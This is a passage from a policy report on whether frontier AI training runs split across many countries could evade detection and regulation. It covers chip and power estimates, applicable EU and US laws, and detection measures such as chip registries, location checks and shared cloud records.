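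A wealthy donor can act faster. The Huang foundation's gift to Marin is paying for what Open Athena calls the largest open training run in history, but training Grok 4 took 200 times as much computing.

#### States and companies

Ten states in a coalition could each build a 20-megawatt data centre. At the cost per megawatt of Anthropic's campus in New Carlisle, each would pay about $640 million. A small, rich country could afford that, and all ten would get a model that none could easily train alone. Kryś and colleagues point out that each country's data could also stay within its borders, while the replicas exchange only what they have learned. This could help governments that want to cooperate but will not export medical or tax records.

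Large companies can pay most easily. Epoch AI reports that the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, so $1.7 billion is about 0.2% of it. But a company with that much money can build efficient data centres, so Epoch AI doubts that frontier companies will train over the ordinary internet. Kryś and colleagues add that these companies can quickly adopt any improvement that the open networks invent, in which case the improvement would not close the gap between them.

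### Dividing a run the size of Grok 4's

A government is unlikely to recognise a frontier run from its own share if that share looks like an ordinary data centre. The size of the share follows from the computing the run needs. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips would have to deliver

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶) = 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits. At 40% of that speed, the run needs

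5.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 146,000 H100s

The chips draw about 200 megawatts in total, or about 1.4 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server and the cooling. The table divides this total equally and does not include the losses from splitting up the run.

| | One host | Each of 10 hosts | Each of 100 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 146,000 | 14,600 | 1,460 |
| Power | 200 MW | 20 MW | 2 MW |
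| US households that use as much electricity | 160,000 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| Computing in 100 days | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The replica penalty might multiply each share by 1.3 to 1.6 with ten hosts and by 1.6 to 2.5 with a hundred, but the shares would still resemble the same kind of data centre.

#### Ten hosts

With ten hosts, each share is still a serious AI cluster. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, as Avraham and colleagues note, and in 2024 that was close to the frontier. In 100 days, one host's chips alone could train a model with about twice as much computing as Epoch AI associates with the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 3. A government that knew about the cluster would have good reason to take an interest in it.

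However, it would not stand out as a frontier site. The New Carlisle campus now has the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s, nearly 50 times one host's share. A government that looks only for the largest data centres would miss one with 14,600 chips.

#### A hundred hosts

With a hundred hosts, each share looks ordinary. Imbue, a start-up, has described experimenting with language models on a cluster of 4,088 H100s, nearly three times one host's share. Nvidia's test of training between two distant cities used about 1,500 GPUs in each, almost exactly one host's share. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, and estimates that AI uses tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide. One host's two megawatts would be too small to notice in that total.

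Whether a cluster looks ordinary also depends on the country. In the United States, 1,460 H100s would attract no attention. In a country with hardly any AI computing, they might be the largest cluster. The government would then know that it had an important data centre, but it could not tell from the building that the chips were doing one percent of a frontier run.

#### A moving target

The example becomes less representative every year as frontier runs grow. If they reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP around the end of 2027, as the trend implies, each of a hundred hosts would need 80 megawatts of H100s. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but not 40 times as much. A developer can keep adding sites, but there are only about 200 countries to put them in, and many have little spare electricity or no access to advanced chips.

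A longer run would need fewer chips. Training for nine months instead of 100 days would cut every share by almost two-thirds. Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to train for much longer than nine months, and expects frontier runs to last that long by around 2027. Some of this saving will therefore already be included in the growth of frontier runs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. This seems more likely for a run of fixed size than for the frontier. Better chips will shrink the data centre needed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each year, until one country's share fits in a few racks, but by then a run of that size will no longer be at the frontier. Whether governments should still worry about such a run depends on what the resulting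 model can do, since the existence of larger models does not make it less dangerous.

#### Work that needs little synchronization

The example treats the whole run as pretraining, which is the hardest case. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a very large run to go to reinforcement learning and generating training text. A developer can spread this work over many countries without the replica penalty. If it made up half of a run's computing, the part that had to synchronize would need only 73,000 chips.

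This is the most plausible way for frontier training to become more dispersed. Ege Erdil cautioned in Transformer that researchers understood reinforcement learning less well than pretraining, so reinforcement learning's future share of computing was uncertain. A coalition could also start from a model that another developer has pretrained and published, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2, but it would then depend on the original developer continuing to publish good models.

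### Who would still see the run

Spreading a frontier run over many countries could hide it from each host without hiding it from everyone. A host sees a building, its electricity use and perhaps its owner. Other people deal with the run as a whole, and they would still know most of what they would know if it were at a single site.

#### Chip sellers and cloud companies

Only a few companies sell advanced AI chips, which makes purchases easier to monitor, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz suggest. Renting chips doesn't hide much either, they told Transformer, because cloud companies record how heavily customers use the chips and the network. A customer who divided a run among several cloud companies would be harder to spot, so Heim and Pilz suggest that the companies share information.

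These records help only if they identify the buyer. An order for 146,000 H100s would have stood out a few years ago, but it now equals about 7% of what Broadcom shipped in one quarter, measured in H100-equivalents. If a hundred unrelated buyers each ordered 1,460, the sales total would not look unusual. If governments created a registry of chips and their owners, it would show more.

Outsiders already make good estimates of how much computing the largest developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five of them, including OpenAI. Outsiders can make estimates across borders too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But such estimates are much easier to make for a few large sites than for hundreds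 of small ones.

Heim and Pilz also expected construction work to reveal a divided run, because many small sites would need huge amounts of new fibre. Newer methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo weaken this argument because they can use existing connections between data centres.

#### Funders and engineers

Someone has to approve and transfer the money. A hundred small budgets attract less attention than one large one, but the people who arrange them know what the total is for. These people include directors, auditors and lenders in a company, and ministries and probably parliaments in a coalition of states.

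Running the sites also takes skilled people. Avraham and colleagues report that Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory. At the same rate, each of a hundred sites would have about five interruptions a week. Some methods let the other replicas continue after a failure, but the broken machine still needs repair, so every site needs technicians. The technicians might not know what the work is for, but the smaller team that designs the model and watches the loss would know.

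#### Coordinators

Someone has to choose the model and the data for all the sites, distribute the software, set the learning rate and decide when to stop. Covenant-72B had a single validator, and Pluralis-8B had a single server that admitted machines. Participants in both runs could work independently most of the time, but whoever controlled the validator or the server could see the entire run.

Future software might spread these tasks among the participants, who would still need common rules and a way to find one another. A permissionless run has to publish both to attract strangers, so it would be dispersed but not secret.

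#### Users of the finished model

The model exists as a whole once training ends, even if no participant held all of it during training. A public release or a commercial service would reveal that somebody had trained it. Kryś and colleagues add that serving a model to many users takes specialised chips, which are usually in large data centres. An owner who used the model privately would need far fewer chips. Discovery at this stage may also come too late for a government that wanted to prevent the training.

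The law and technology scholar Milton Mueller is more sceptical. He argues that computing for AI is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes this argument seriously. It is persuasive for small models, but for a frontier run a government does not have to watch every computer, because so few organisations can buy the chips, raise the money and hire the team. Mueller's argument will become more persuasive as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

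### Three kinds of project

#### An open coalition

Ten or a hundred governments could openly divide a frontier run among themselves. None would host a site of frontier size, but all would know about the run because they had agreed to it. Governments outside the coalition would probably know too, because open projects tend to publish their progress. Open Athena, for example, links to a page where anyone can follow Marin's run live.

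Authority over the run is therefore a harder problem for a coalition than secrecy. A single member could regulate its own share of the run but could not stop it. If one of ten members withdrew and closed its site, the other nine could carry on with 90% of the chips. Members with full replicas of the model could also continue alone, more slowly and under their own rules.

The same freedom to leave makes a coalition hard to hold together. Its members would have to agree on the data, who may use the model, and what to do if it turned out to be dangerous. Covenant AI and Bittensor fell out over control and money within weeks of announcing their success, and they had far less at stake. A coalition of small states is technically possible, but it would need a stronger agreement than any decentralized project has had so far.

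#### One company

A company avoids these disagreements because it owns or rents every site. It could put 20 megawatts in each of ten countries, and each host would see a medium-sized data centre belonging to a well-known firm. The company's home government could still ask for records of the entire run and order the company to stop it.

This protection depends on the home government's willingness to use it. If that government chose not to regulate, the host countries would have to combine what they knew, and each might have authority over only a tenth of the run and no right to see the rest. A company could also move its headquarters, though its engineers, its customers and its access to American chips would be harder to move.

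Companies have little commercial reason to divide a run this finely, since large sites in one country can supply enough electricity and every extra country adds rules and security risks. If a company did this without an obvious reason, such as cheap power or a local partner, regulators might become curious.

#### A hidden project

A secret project has the strongest reason to keep its sites small, but it also has the most to lose from having many of them. The most direct analysis is by Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants strict limits on AI development. In simulations, Rahman finds that runs above existing legal thresholds are feasible on clusters too small to require registration, though the cost rises steeply with the size of the run.

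Being feasible is not the same as staying secret. Suppose that each site independently has some chance of exposing the project, for example through an accident or an employee who talks. With ten sites and a 10% chance at each, the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

With a hundred sites and a 1% chance at each, it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Splitting the project across ten times as many sites would barely reduce the chance of discovery, even if each site became ten times less likely to reveal it. The sites' risks are not independent, since one informant at the centre could expose the whole project. But a government that discovered a single small site might mistake it for an ordinary business. It would learn more if it could compare its findings with those of other governments.

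Foreign sites are a poor choice for most secret projects. A large state could train the model on its own territory, where it controls the police, the electricity company and the land records. Each site abroad would put chips, and usually a copy of the model, within reach of another government. A private group has no territory, so it would lose less protection by spreading out. But it would also have the most trouble obtaining 146,000 advanced chips and more than a billion dollars without anyone asking what they were for.

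## Which laws would still reach a run split across borders?

Most laws on large training runs would still apply to a run split across borders, because they concern the finished model, its developer or the chips. Splitting the run would mainly avoid rules that apply to single sites above a certain size. But if the run belonged to many strangers or to several governments, it could be unclear who had to comply.

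| What the rule attaches to | Example | Effect of dividing the run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's total training compute | Thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in three US states | The total stays the same, but outsiders find it harder to check |
| The developer | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | None for a single company, but potentially large for a run without an owner |
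| The market | The EU AI Act | None |
| The chips | US export controls | None, because the rules assess each chip separately |
| The site | Cluster reports under US Executive Order 14110, until 2025 | Each site can fall below the threshold |

Many laws combine several of these tests. The EU's strictest duties for AI models normally apply only if the model passes the compute threshold, someone offers it in the EU, and that person or company counts as its provider. So a run can be far above the threshold without the duties applying.

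### How the EU counts computing

The EU AI Act has basic rules for "general-purpose" AI models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Grok 4's training took about 50 times that much. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the version of 27 July 2026, which has the same threshold.

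The location of the chips does not affect this total. If a hundred hosts equally shared a run the size of Grok 4's, each would perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold. The Act would still apply to the model, because the whole run would total 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A company can't restart the count between phases of training either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with the large pretraining run, and anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, as part of the same model. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

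The provider has to estimate the total before pretraining starts. If it expects to pass the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the number of FLOP to two significant figures and explaining the estimate. If it expects to stay below, it must keep tracking the total. This is easy for a company with many sites because it has to plan their combined computing anyway.

#### Several developers in a row

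The law is less clear when unrelated developers train the same model one after another. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose one developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes it, and a second developer then adds 2.7 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold, but the first developer stayed below it and the second used only 30% of the original compute. The Commission could still hold one of them responsible, because it calls the one-third test "indicative". Splitting the training this way would also not avoid the rules if the second developer were really working for the first.

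#### Checking the total

The threshold depends on developers' own estimates. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared runs.

Kryś and colleagues warn of "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a run into smaller workloads and places them with different cloud companies to avoid attention. Splitting the run doesn't change the developer's legal duties, but a regulator would need records from every cloud company involved to disprove a false total for the compute used. Kryś and colleagues think work on customer identity checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with this.

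### Where the developer offers the model

The AI Act applies to a provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Offering the model through an online service, a chatbot or a free download can count as placing it on the market, if the provider does so in the course of a commercial activity. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, with an exception for some open models.

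This approach covers models trained abroad, but it can miss models trained in the EU. A company could spread a training run over five EU countries and offer the model only in Asia. Hosting the chips in the EU would not by itself make the company a provider under the Act.

A foreign developer can also rule out use of its model in the EU. If it does so clearly and another company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider.

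### How three US states define the developer

California, New York and Illinois all regulate models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same definition. The amendments brought the law close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

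Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, is similar. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first such state law to require independent safety audits. The Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
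| Who can be a "person" | Not defined in the act | Individuals, companies and other nongovernmental groups | The same |
| Stated link to the state | None | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in the state | The same, for the duty to file a disclosure statement |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

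None of these definitions depends on the size or number of data centres. A company that starts a frontier run counts as the developer even if contractors in other countries do all the computing. A single site in New York would probably be enough for that state's law to apply. California's act has no comparable clause, so a court might have to decide how strong a connection to the state it requires.

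The heaviest duties and the main penalties apply only to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic information when they release a model.

An earlier draft of the Illinois bill also covered models modified by someone unaffiliated with the original developer. It made the modifier responsible for the modified version, if the modifier met the definition, and released the original developer from responsibility for that version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed to delete this passage, and the engrossed bill does not contain it. Responsibility in such cases therefore depends on the general definition.

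All three states may need to adjust their definitions as training changes. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who falls under the law.

### The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* compares with the one in Illinois. A developer could not avoid this rule by dividing a run, but could avoid a second one, which required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

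A cluster counted only if it met three conditions:

- The machines were together in one data centre.
- Data-centre links of more than 100 Gbit/s connected them.
- They could in theory perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits per number. A company with 146,000 H100s, enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, would have had to report the cluster if it was all at one site, but not if there were 73,000 at each of two sites. The order didn't specify the number of bits. H100s are twice as fast at 8 bits, so by that measure the company would have needed three sites to avoid reporting.

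Removing the single-data-centre condition would have fixed only part of the problem. Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites might then have counted as one cluster, because their connection is far faster than 100 Gbit/s. Sites that used Decoupled DiLoCo over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s would still have counted separately.

The developer would have had to report the model in either case, because that duty depended on total training compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both duties.

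A much lower site threshold can cover the sites in a split run, but it yields less useful information. EU rules on energy efficiency require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. Each of the hundred two-megawatt sites in the Grok 4 example would probably exceed that. The reports would show that a data centre existed, but not that its chips were being used to train a frontier model.

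### Export controls

US export controls attach to the chip. Since October 2023, one of the main tests has multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value. A score of 4,800 or more puts a data-centre chip under the strictest controls:

A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992

H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Exporters need a licence to send such chips to China and certain other countries, and the rules can also apply when someone later re-exports the chips. The licence requirement doesn't depend on how many chips a buyer puts at one site, so a hundred buyers with 1,460 H100s each need the same permissions as one buyer with 146,000.

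The original rules of October 2022 also set a threshold for how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek used H800s to train V3. The 2023 rules dropped that threshold, so Nvidia could no longer avoid the controls by slowing only the links.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant because a divided run needs at least as much computing as an undivided one. They suggest that governments also consider controls on networking equipment inside servers and on chip memory speed. This makes sense for divided runs because every replica still needs its own chips to exchange data quickly.

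The rules leave two openings for a run split across borders. The first is renting chips in another country over the internet. The renter doesn't import the chips, so the controls on shipments may not apply. The US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that cloud companies might need a licence if they knew a customer's model would serve certain military purposes, but this covers only some cases.

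Laws could also reach the run through the model itself, since every foreign site with a full replica has a copy. In January 2025, the Commerce Department published a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished parameters of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and limited how many advanced chips many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

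Policy on sales to China has also changed repeatedly. In January 2026, the department began reviewing applications for chips such as the H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. A coalition or company planning a run across several countries therefore can't assume that its members will be able to buy the same chips next year.

### A company training in five countries

Suppose an American company divides a run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equally among five countries and sells access to the model in the EU. The model would still exceed the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, even though each country's share only equals it, because the laws count all the compute that went into the model.

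The company is the provider under the AI Act. It would still be the provider if it gave each site to a separate subsidiary, because the Act's definition also includes a company that has a model developed for it and offers it under its own name. It must notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU and meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

Only the Commission can enforce these duties. The Act lets it fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and ask the provider to withdraw a model. A company that earns money in the EU therefore has good reason to comply, even if none of its chips are there.

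If the company has revenues above $500 million and a sufficient connection with California, New York or Illinois, it also has the full duties of a large developer there. These duties apply even if the company doesn't sell the model. New York, for example, requires summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $3 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier run.

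The five host countries are in a weaker position, because hosting a fifth of the run gives none of them authority over the rest under any of these laws. Each can apply its own rules on electricity, construction or security to its local site, and the United States can control chip exports to that site.

The law is least certain if the company keeps the model out of the EU and uses it only internally. The Commission's guidelines cover internal use that is essential to serving others or affects people's rights in the EU. It's unclear whether this includes, for instance, using the model abroad to design a product that the company later sells in Europe.

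### A permissionless run without an owner

Suppose that strangers train a model together, no company or foundation organises the run, and the software publishes the parameters when training ends. Which laws apply depends first on the size of the run. Covenant-72B, the largest permissionless run so far, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a language model is general-purpose, so a model of this size would probably face the EU's basic rules. But the run used only about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a two-hundredth of the threshold in the state laws.

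An open licence removes some of the basic duties if the model is also free to use. For example, the provider doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Paying contributors in tokens probably doesn't cancel the exemption, because the guidelines deal with charging users. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't get the exemption.

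#### Finding the provider

Someone has to count as the provider before the Commission can enforce anything. Under the guidelines, if a group has a model developed and offers it, the provider is usually the group's coordinator but may be the group itself. Covenant AI was an obvious coordinator for Covenant-72B. A run without an organiser would leave weaker candidates, such as the person who wrote the software, the operator of the validator, or whoever uploaded the finished model. Hosting the download does not by itself make a website the provider.

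A European company that later builds the model into a product becomes the model's provider under the guidelines if the original developer clearly excluded the EU. If nobody excluded the EU, the unknown developer remains nominally responsible for the model. The company would still have any duties that apply to its own AI system, but the guidelines don't clearly give it the duties for the model.

The definitions in New York and Illinois fit this case better, because a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert". That might include people who follow the same protocol to train one model, though they could argue that they never agreed on anything with one another. Even if a court rejected this argument, a network with revenues of $500 million or less would owe only the duties of a smaller developer and would not face the main penalties.

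Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cryptocurrency. In 2023, a federal court in California treated Ooki DAO, a trading project that token holders ran by voting, as an association that a regulator could sue. The court imposed a penalty of about $640,000. Nobody appeared to defend Ooki DAO, so the ruling is a weak guide to how a contested case would end.

#### The owner of one server

A contributor who supplied one server is unlikely to count as the model's developer. In California and New York, a developer must have used, or intend to use, more computing than the state threshold. A server with eight H100s, running for 100 days at 40% of its rated speed, performs about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1/3,700 of that threshold. Illinois has a looser definition, but it would be odd to say that one server's owner had "trained" the whole model. The EU's definition probably doesn't cover the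 contributor either, because they don't offer the model under their own name.

The main risk for the contributor is shared liability. If a court treated all the participants as one group, general laws on partnerships and associations might make individual members responsible for the group's debts. This could depend on whether members voted on decisions, shared the income or merely rented out a machine. New York also sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops a "large frontier model" partly in the state without filing the required disclosure. The clause probably doesn't reach someone with one server, because only large developers have to file that disclosure, but the act never defines a "large frontier model".

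Export controls would apply to the contributor as usual. The contributor might need a licence to ship the server to another country, but chip export controls don't generally prevent the server's lawful owner from using it at home.

### A coalition of states

Suppose ten governments train a frontier model and let only their own ministries use it. The run would have a clear organiser, but many of the laws either exclude governments or would be hard to enforce against them. New York and Illinois limit the definition of "person" to nongovernmental bodies. California's SB 53 does not define the term, but the state would find it very hard to enforce the law against foreign governments, which have wide immunity in American courts.

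A private contractor could still have legal duties. If the coalition hired an American company to run the training, that company might itself count as a "person" who trained a frontier model. State officials could then demand reports from the company and fine it, although they could not regulate the coalition directly.

The EU's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a coalition of governments isn't automatically exempt from the AI Act. If the coalition has no EU members and doesn't offer the model in the EU, there is little basis for applying the Act. It is less clear whether the Act applies if some members are EU countries. The definition of a market requires commercial activity, and sharing a model among ministries may not qualify. But if officials used the model to decide on people's benefits or visas, the guidelines' example about people's rights might apply. The Act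 also excludes military, national security and purely scientific uses, and a coalition could easily claim one of these exclusions.

The coalition's members would therefore be its main regulators, under whatever agreement they had made with one another. An outside government would have the most influence through chip exports. The United States could refuse export licences or attach conditions to them, if its controls covered the member receiving the chips. That influence would be much weaker once the coalition had its chips, because the members could train on them for years without another shipment.

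## What could governments do to detect or stop such a run?

Governments are most likely to detect a divided run by tracking chips and the people who buy or rent them, because the individual sites may be too small to notice. Several of the tools for this do not exist yet, and none works well in a country that refuses to cooperate. Stopping a run is straightforward if one company controls it, but if nobody does, each government can only shut down the machines on its own territory.

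### Compute structuring

In finance, structuring means splitting a large transaction into smaller ones to stay below the amount that banks must report. In compute structuring, a developer similarly divides a training run into smaller workloads so that none of them triggers a rule. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes two ways to do this. The workloads can run one after another, each continuing from the model the previous one produced, or they can run at the same time and exchange updates. Low-communication training has made the second option much more practical.

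Splitting a training run across many sites weakens oversight that depends on seeing large data centres. In 2024, Sastry and 18 co-authors argued for governing AI through computing power, which they said has properties that no other input to AI has, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*. One advantage has been that the computing for large models is easy to find, but this holds only while the sites are big. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By that standard, a government could probably find a site with a tenth of the computing power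 for a run the size of Grok 4's (14,600 H100s), but might miss one with a hundredth (1,460).

Rahman rated six possible measures on how well they would work against private groups and against states, and on how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
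| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration of clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limits on connection speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

These ratings reflect one researcher's judgement rather than test results. They also leave out checks by cloud companies, which might be among the quickest measures to introduce.

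### Registries of chips

A registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip, and owners would have to report every transfer and disposal. Fist and Grunewald proposed one in 2023 to help enforce US export controls. Rahman expects a registry to be especially useful against divided runs, because they need more chips than undivided ones to produce an equally good model.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds a machine essential to the process. Inspectors at a few factories could count the chips and follow them to their first owners.

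Millions of chips are already in use, and governments would have to find them through sales records, interviews with technicians and, if necessary, police investigations. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This seems right, because a run of a given size needs the same number of chips however many others exist. Some people argue that the search is unnecessary because new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, but that would reduce only the old chips' share, not their number.

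A more basic limitation is that a registry shows who has the chips but not how they are used, so a hundred owners jointly training one model could look like a hundred unrelated businesses.

### Location checks

A registry would be more useful if chips could prove where they are. Rahman describes a method that Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge, the chip sends back an answer that only it can compute, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

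distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a chip answers a server's message within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres from that server. A chip that close to Brussels could be in Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, France, Germany or England. Answers to servers in several cities would narrow the area. But even a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 15 kilometres, so the method is better at identifying a region than a building.

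Chip makers would have to build in the necessary security, and owners would have to keep their chips connected. If most chips took part, a large number disconnecting at once would alert the authorities. According to Rahman, current chips lack these mechanisms and many can't be upgraded to add them, so the scheme wouldn't cover those chips for as long as they remain in use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state. They are more hopeful than Rahman about upgrading old chips. Once these controls exist, they think the upgrades might take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

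### Customer checks and shared cloud records

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud companies should verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing, much as banks do. Heim and other researchers wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a cloud company can recognise a run spread over its own data centres relatively easily. Detection is harder when a customer splits a run among several companies, because none of them sees the whole run.

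Seferis and Fist worked out how the companies could combine their records:

1. Each company compares every workload with three thresholds, for the total number of operations, the operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above any of them as possible training.
2. The companies report large workloads to one another or to a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names.
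3. For each customer, the regulator adds up workloads that ran one after another, and workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
4. If the combined size or speed is above the limit, the regulator investigates.

Suppose a customer splits a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally among eight cloud companies. Each company handles about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below a legal threshold of 10²⁶. But Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of around 10²⁴ for the first step, so all eight companies would report their part, and the third step would recover the true total.

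Cloud companies already collect most of this information, and can do so without reading customers' code or data. Systems for reporting it to a central body are less developed, because governments in America, Europe and China would have to agree on how to do it. The method would also produce false alarms, because Seferis and Fist chose to flag doubtful cases. They consider this acceptable because few customers can afford such large workloads.

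They base their claim that the method would work on analysis, not on tests with real customers. They acknowledge that it would fail if the parts of a run could train while exchanging almost no data, but current methods require more than that. If a model with 2 trillion parameters took 100,000 steps and its replicas exchanged 4-bit values every 100 steps, each site would send about a petabyte (a million gigabytes). Cloud companies record how much data enters and leaves their clusters.

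The first step, in which each company recognises training on its own chips, may be the weaker one. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that the whole scheme depends on it. If a company misses its part of the run, the regulator can't include that part in the total.

The scheme also has gaps in its coverage. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a customer would struggle to find more than ten with enough capacity. Covering those companies may be enough if a run is divided into a few large parts. If it is split into a hundred parts, many more companies could host one, so the smaller companies would have to share their records too. The scheme does not cover developers that own their chips or volunteers who contribute machines from home.

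### Registering clusters under a draft treaty

Governments could require owners to register clusters far smaller than a frontier data centre. Scher and colleagues, who like Rahman work at MIRI, propose this as part of a treaty to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe such AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither is ready to sign it.

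The treaty would set these limits on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and officials may monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

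Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computing as the treaty would allow. Covenant-72B, which used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, would have needed approval from inspectors physically present where it was trained. A run that anyone can join from anywhere could hardly meet that condition, so the treaty would in practice end permissionless runs above 10²² FLOP.

Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Scher and colleagues chose the figure to match the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed with 8-bit numbers would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴. Owners of somewhat larger clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility, but they could still own them and use them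 remotely.

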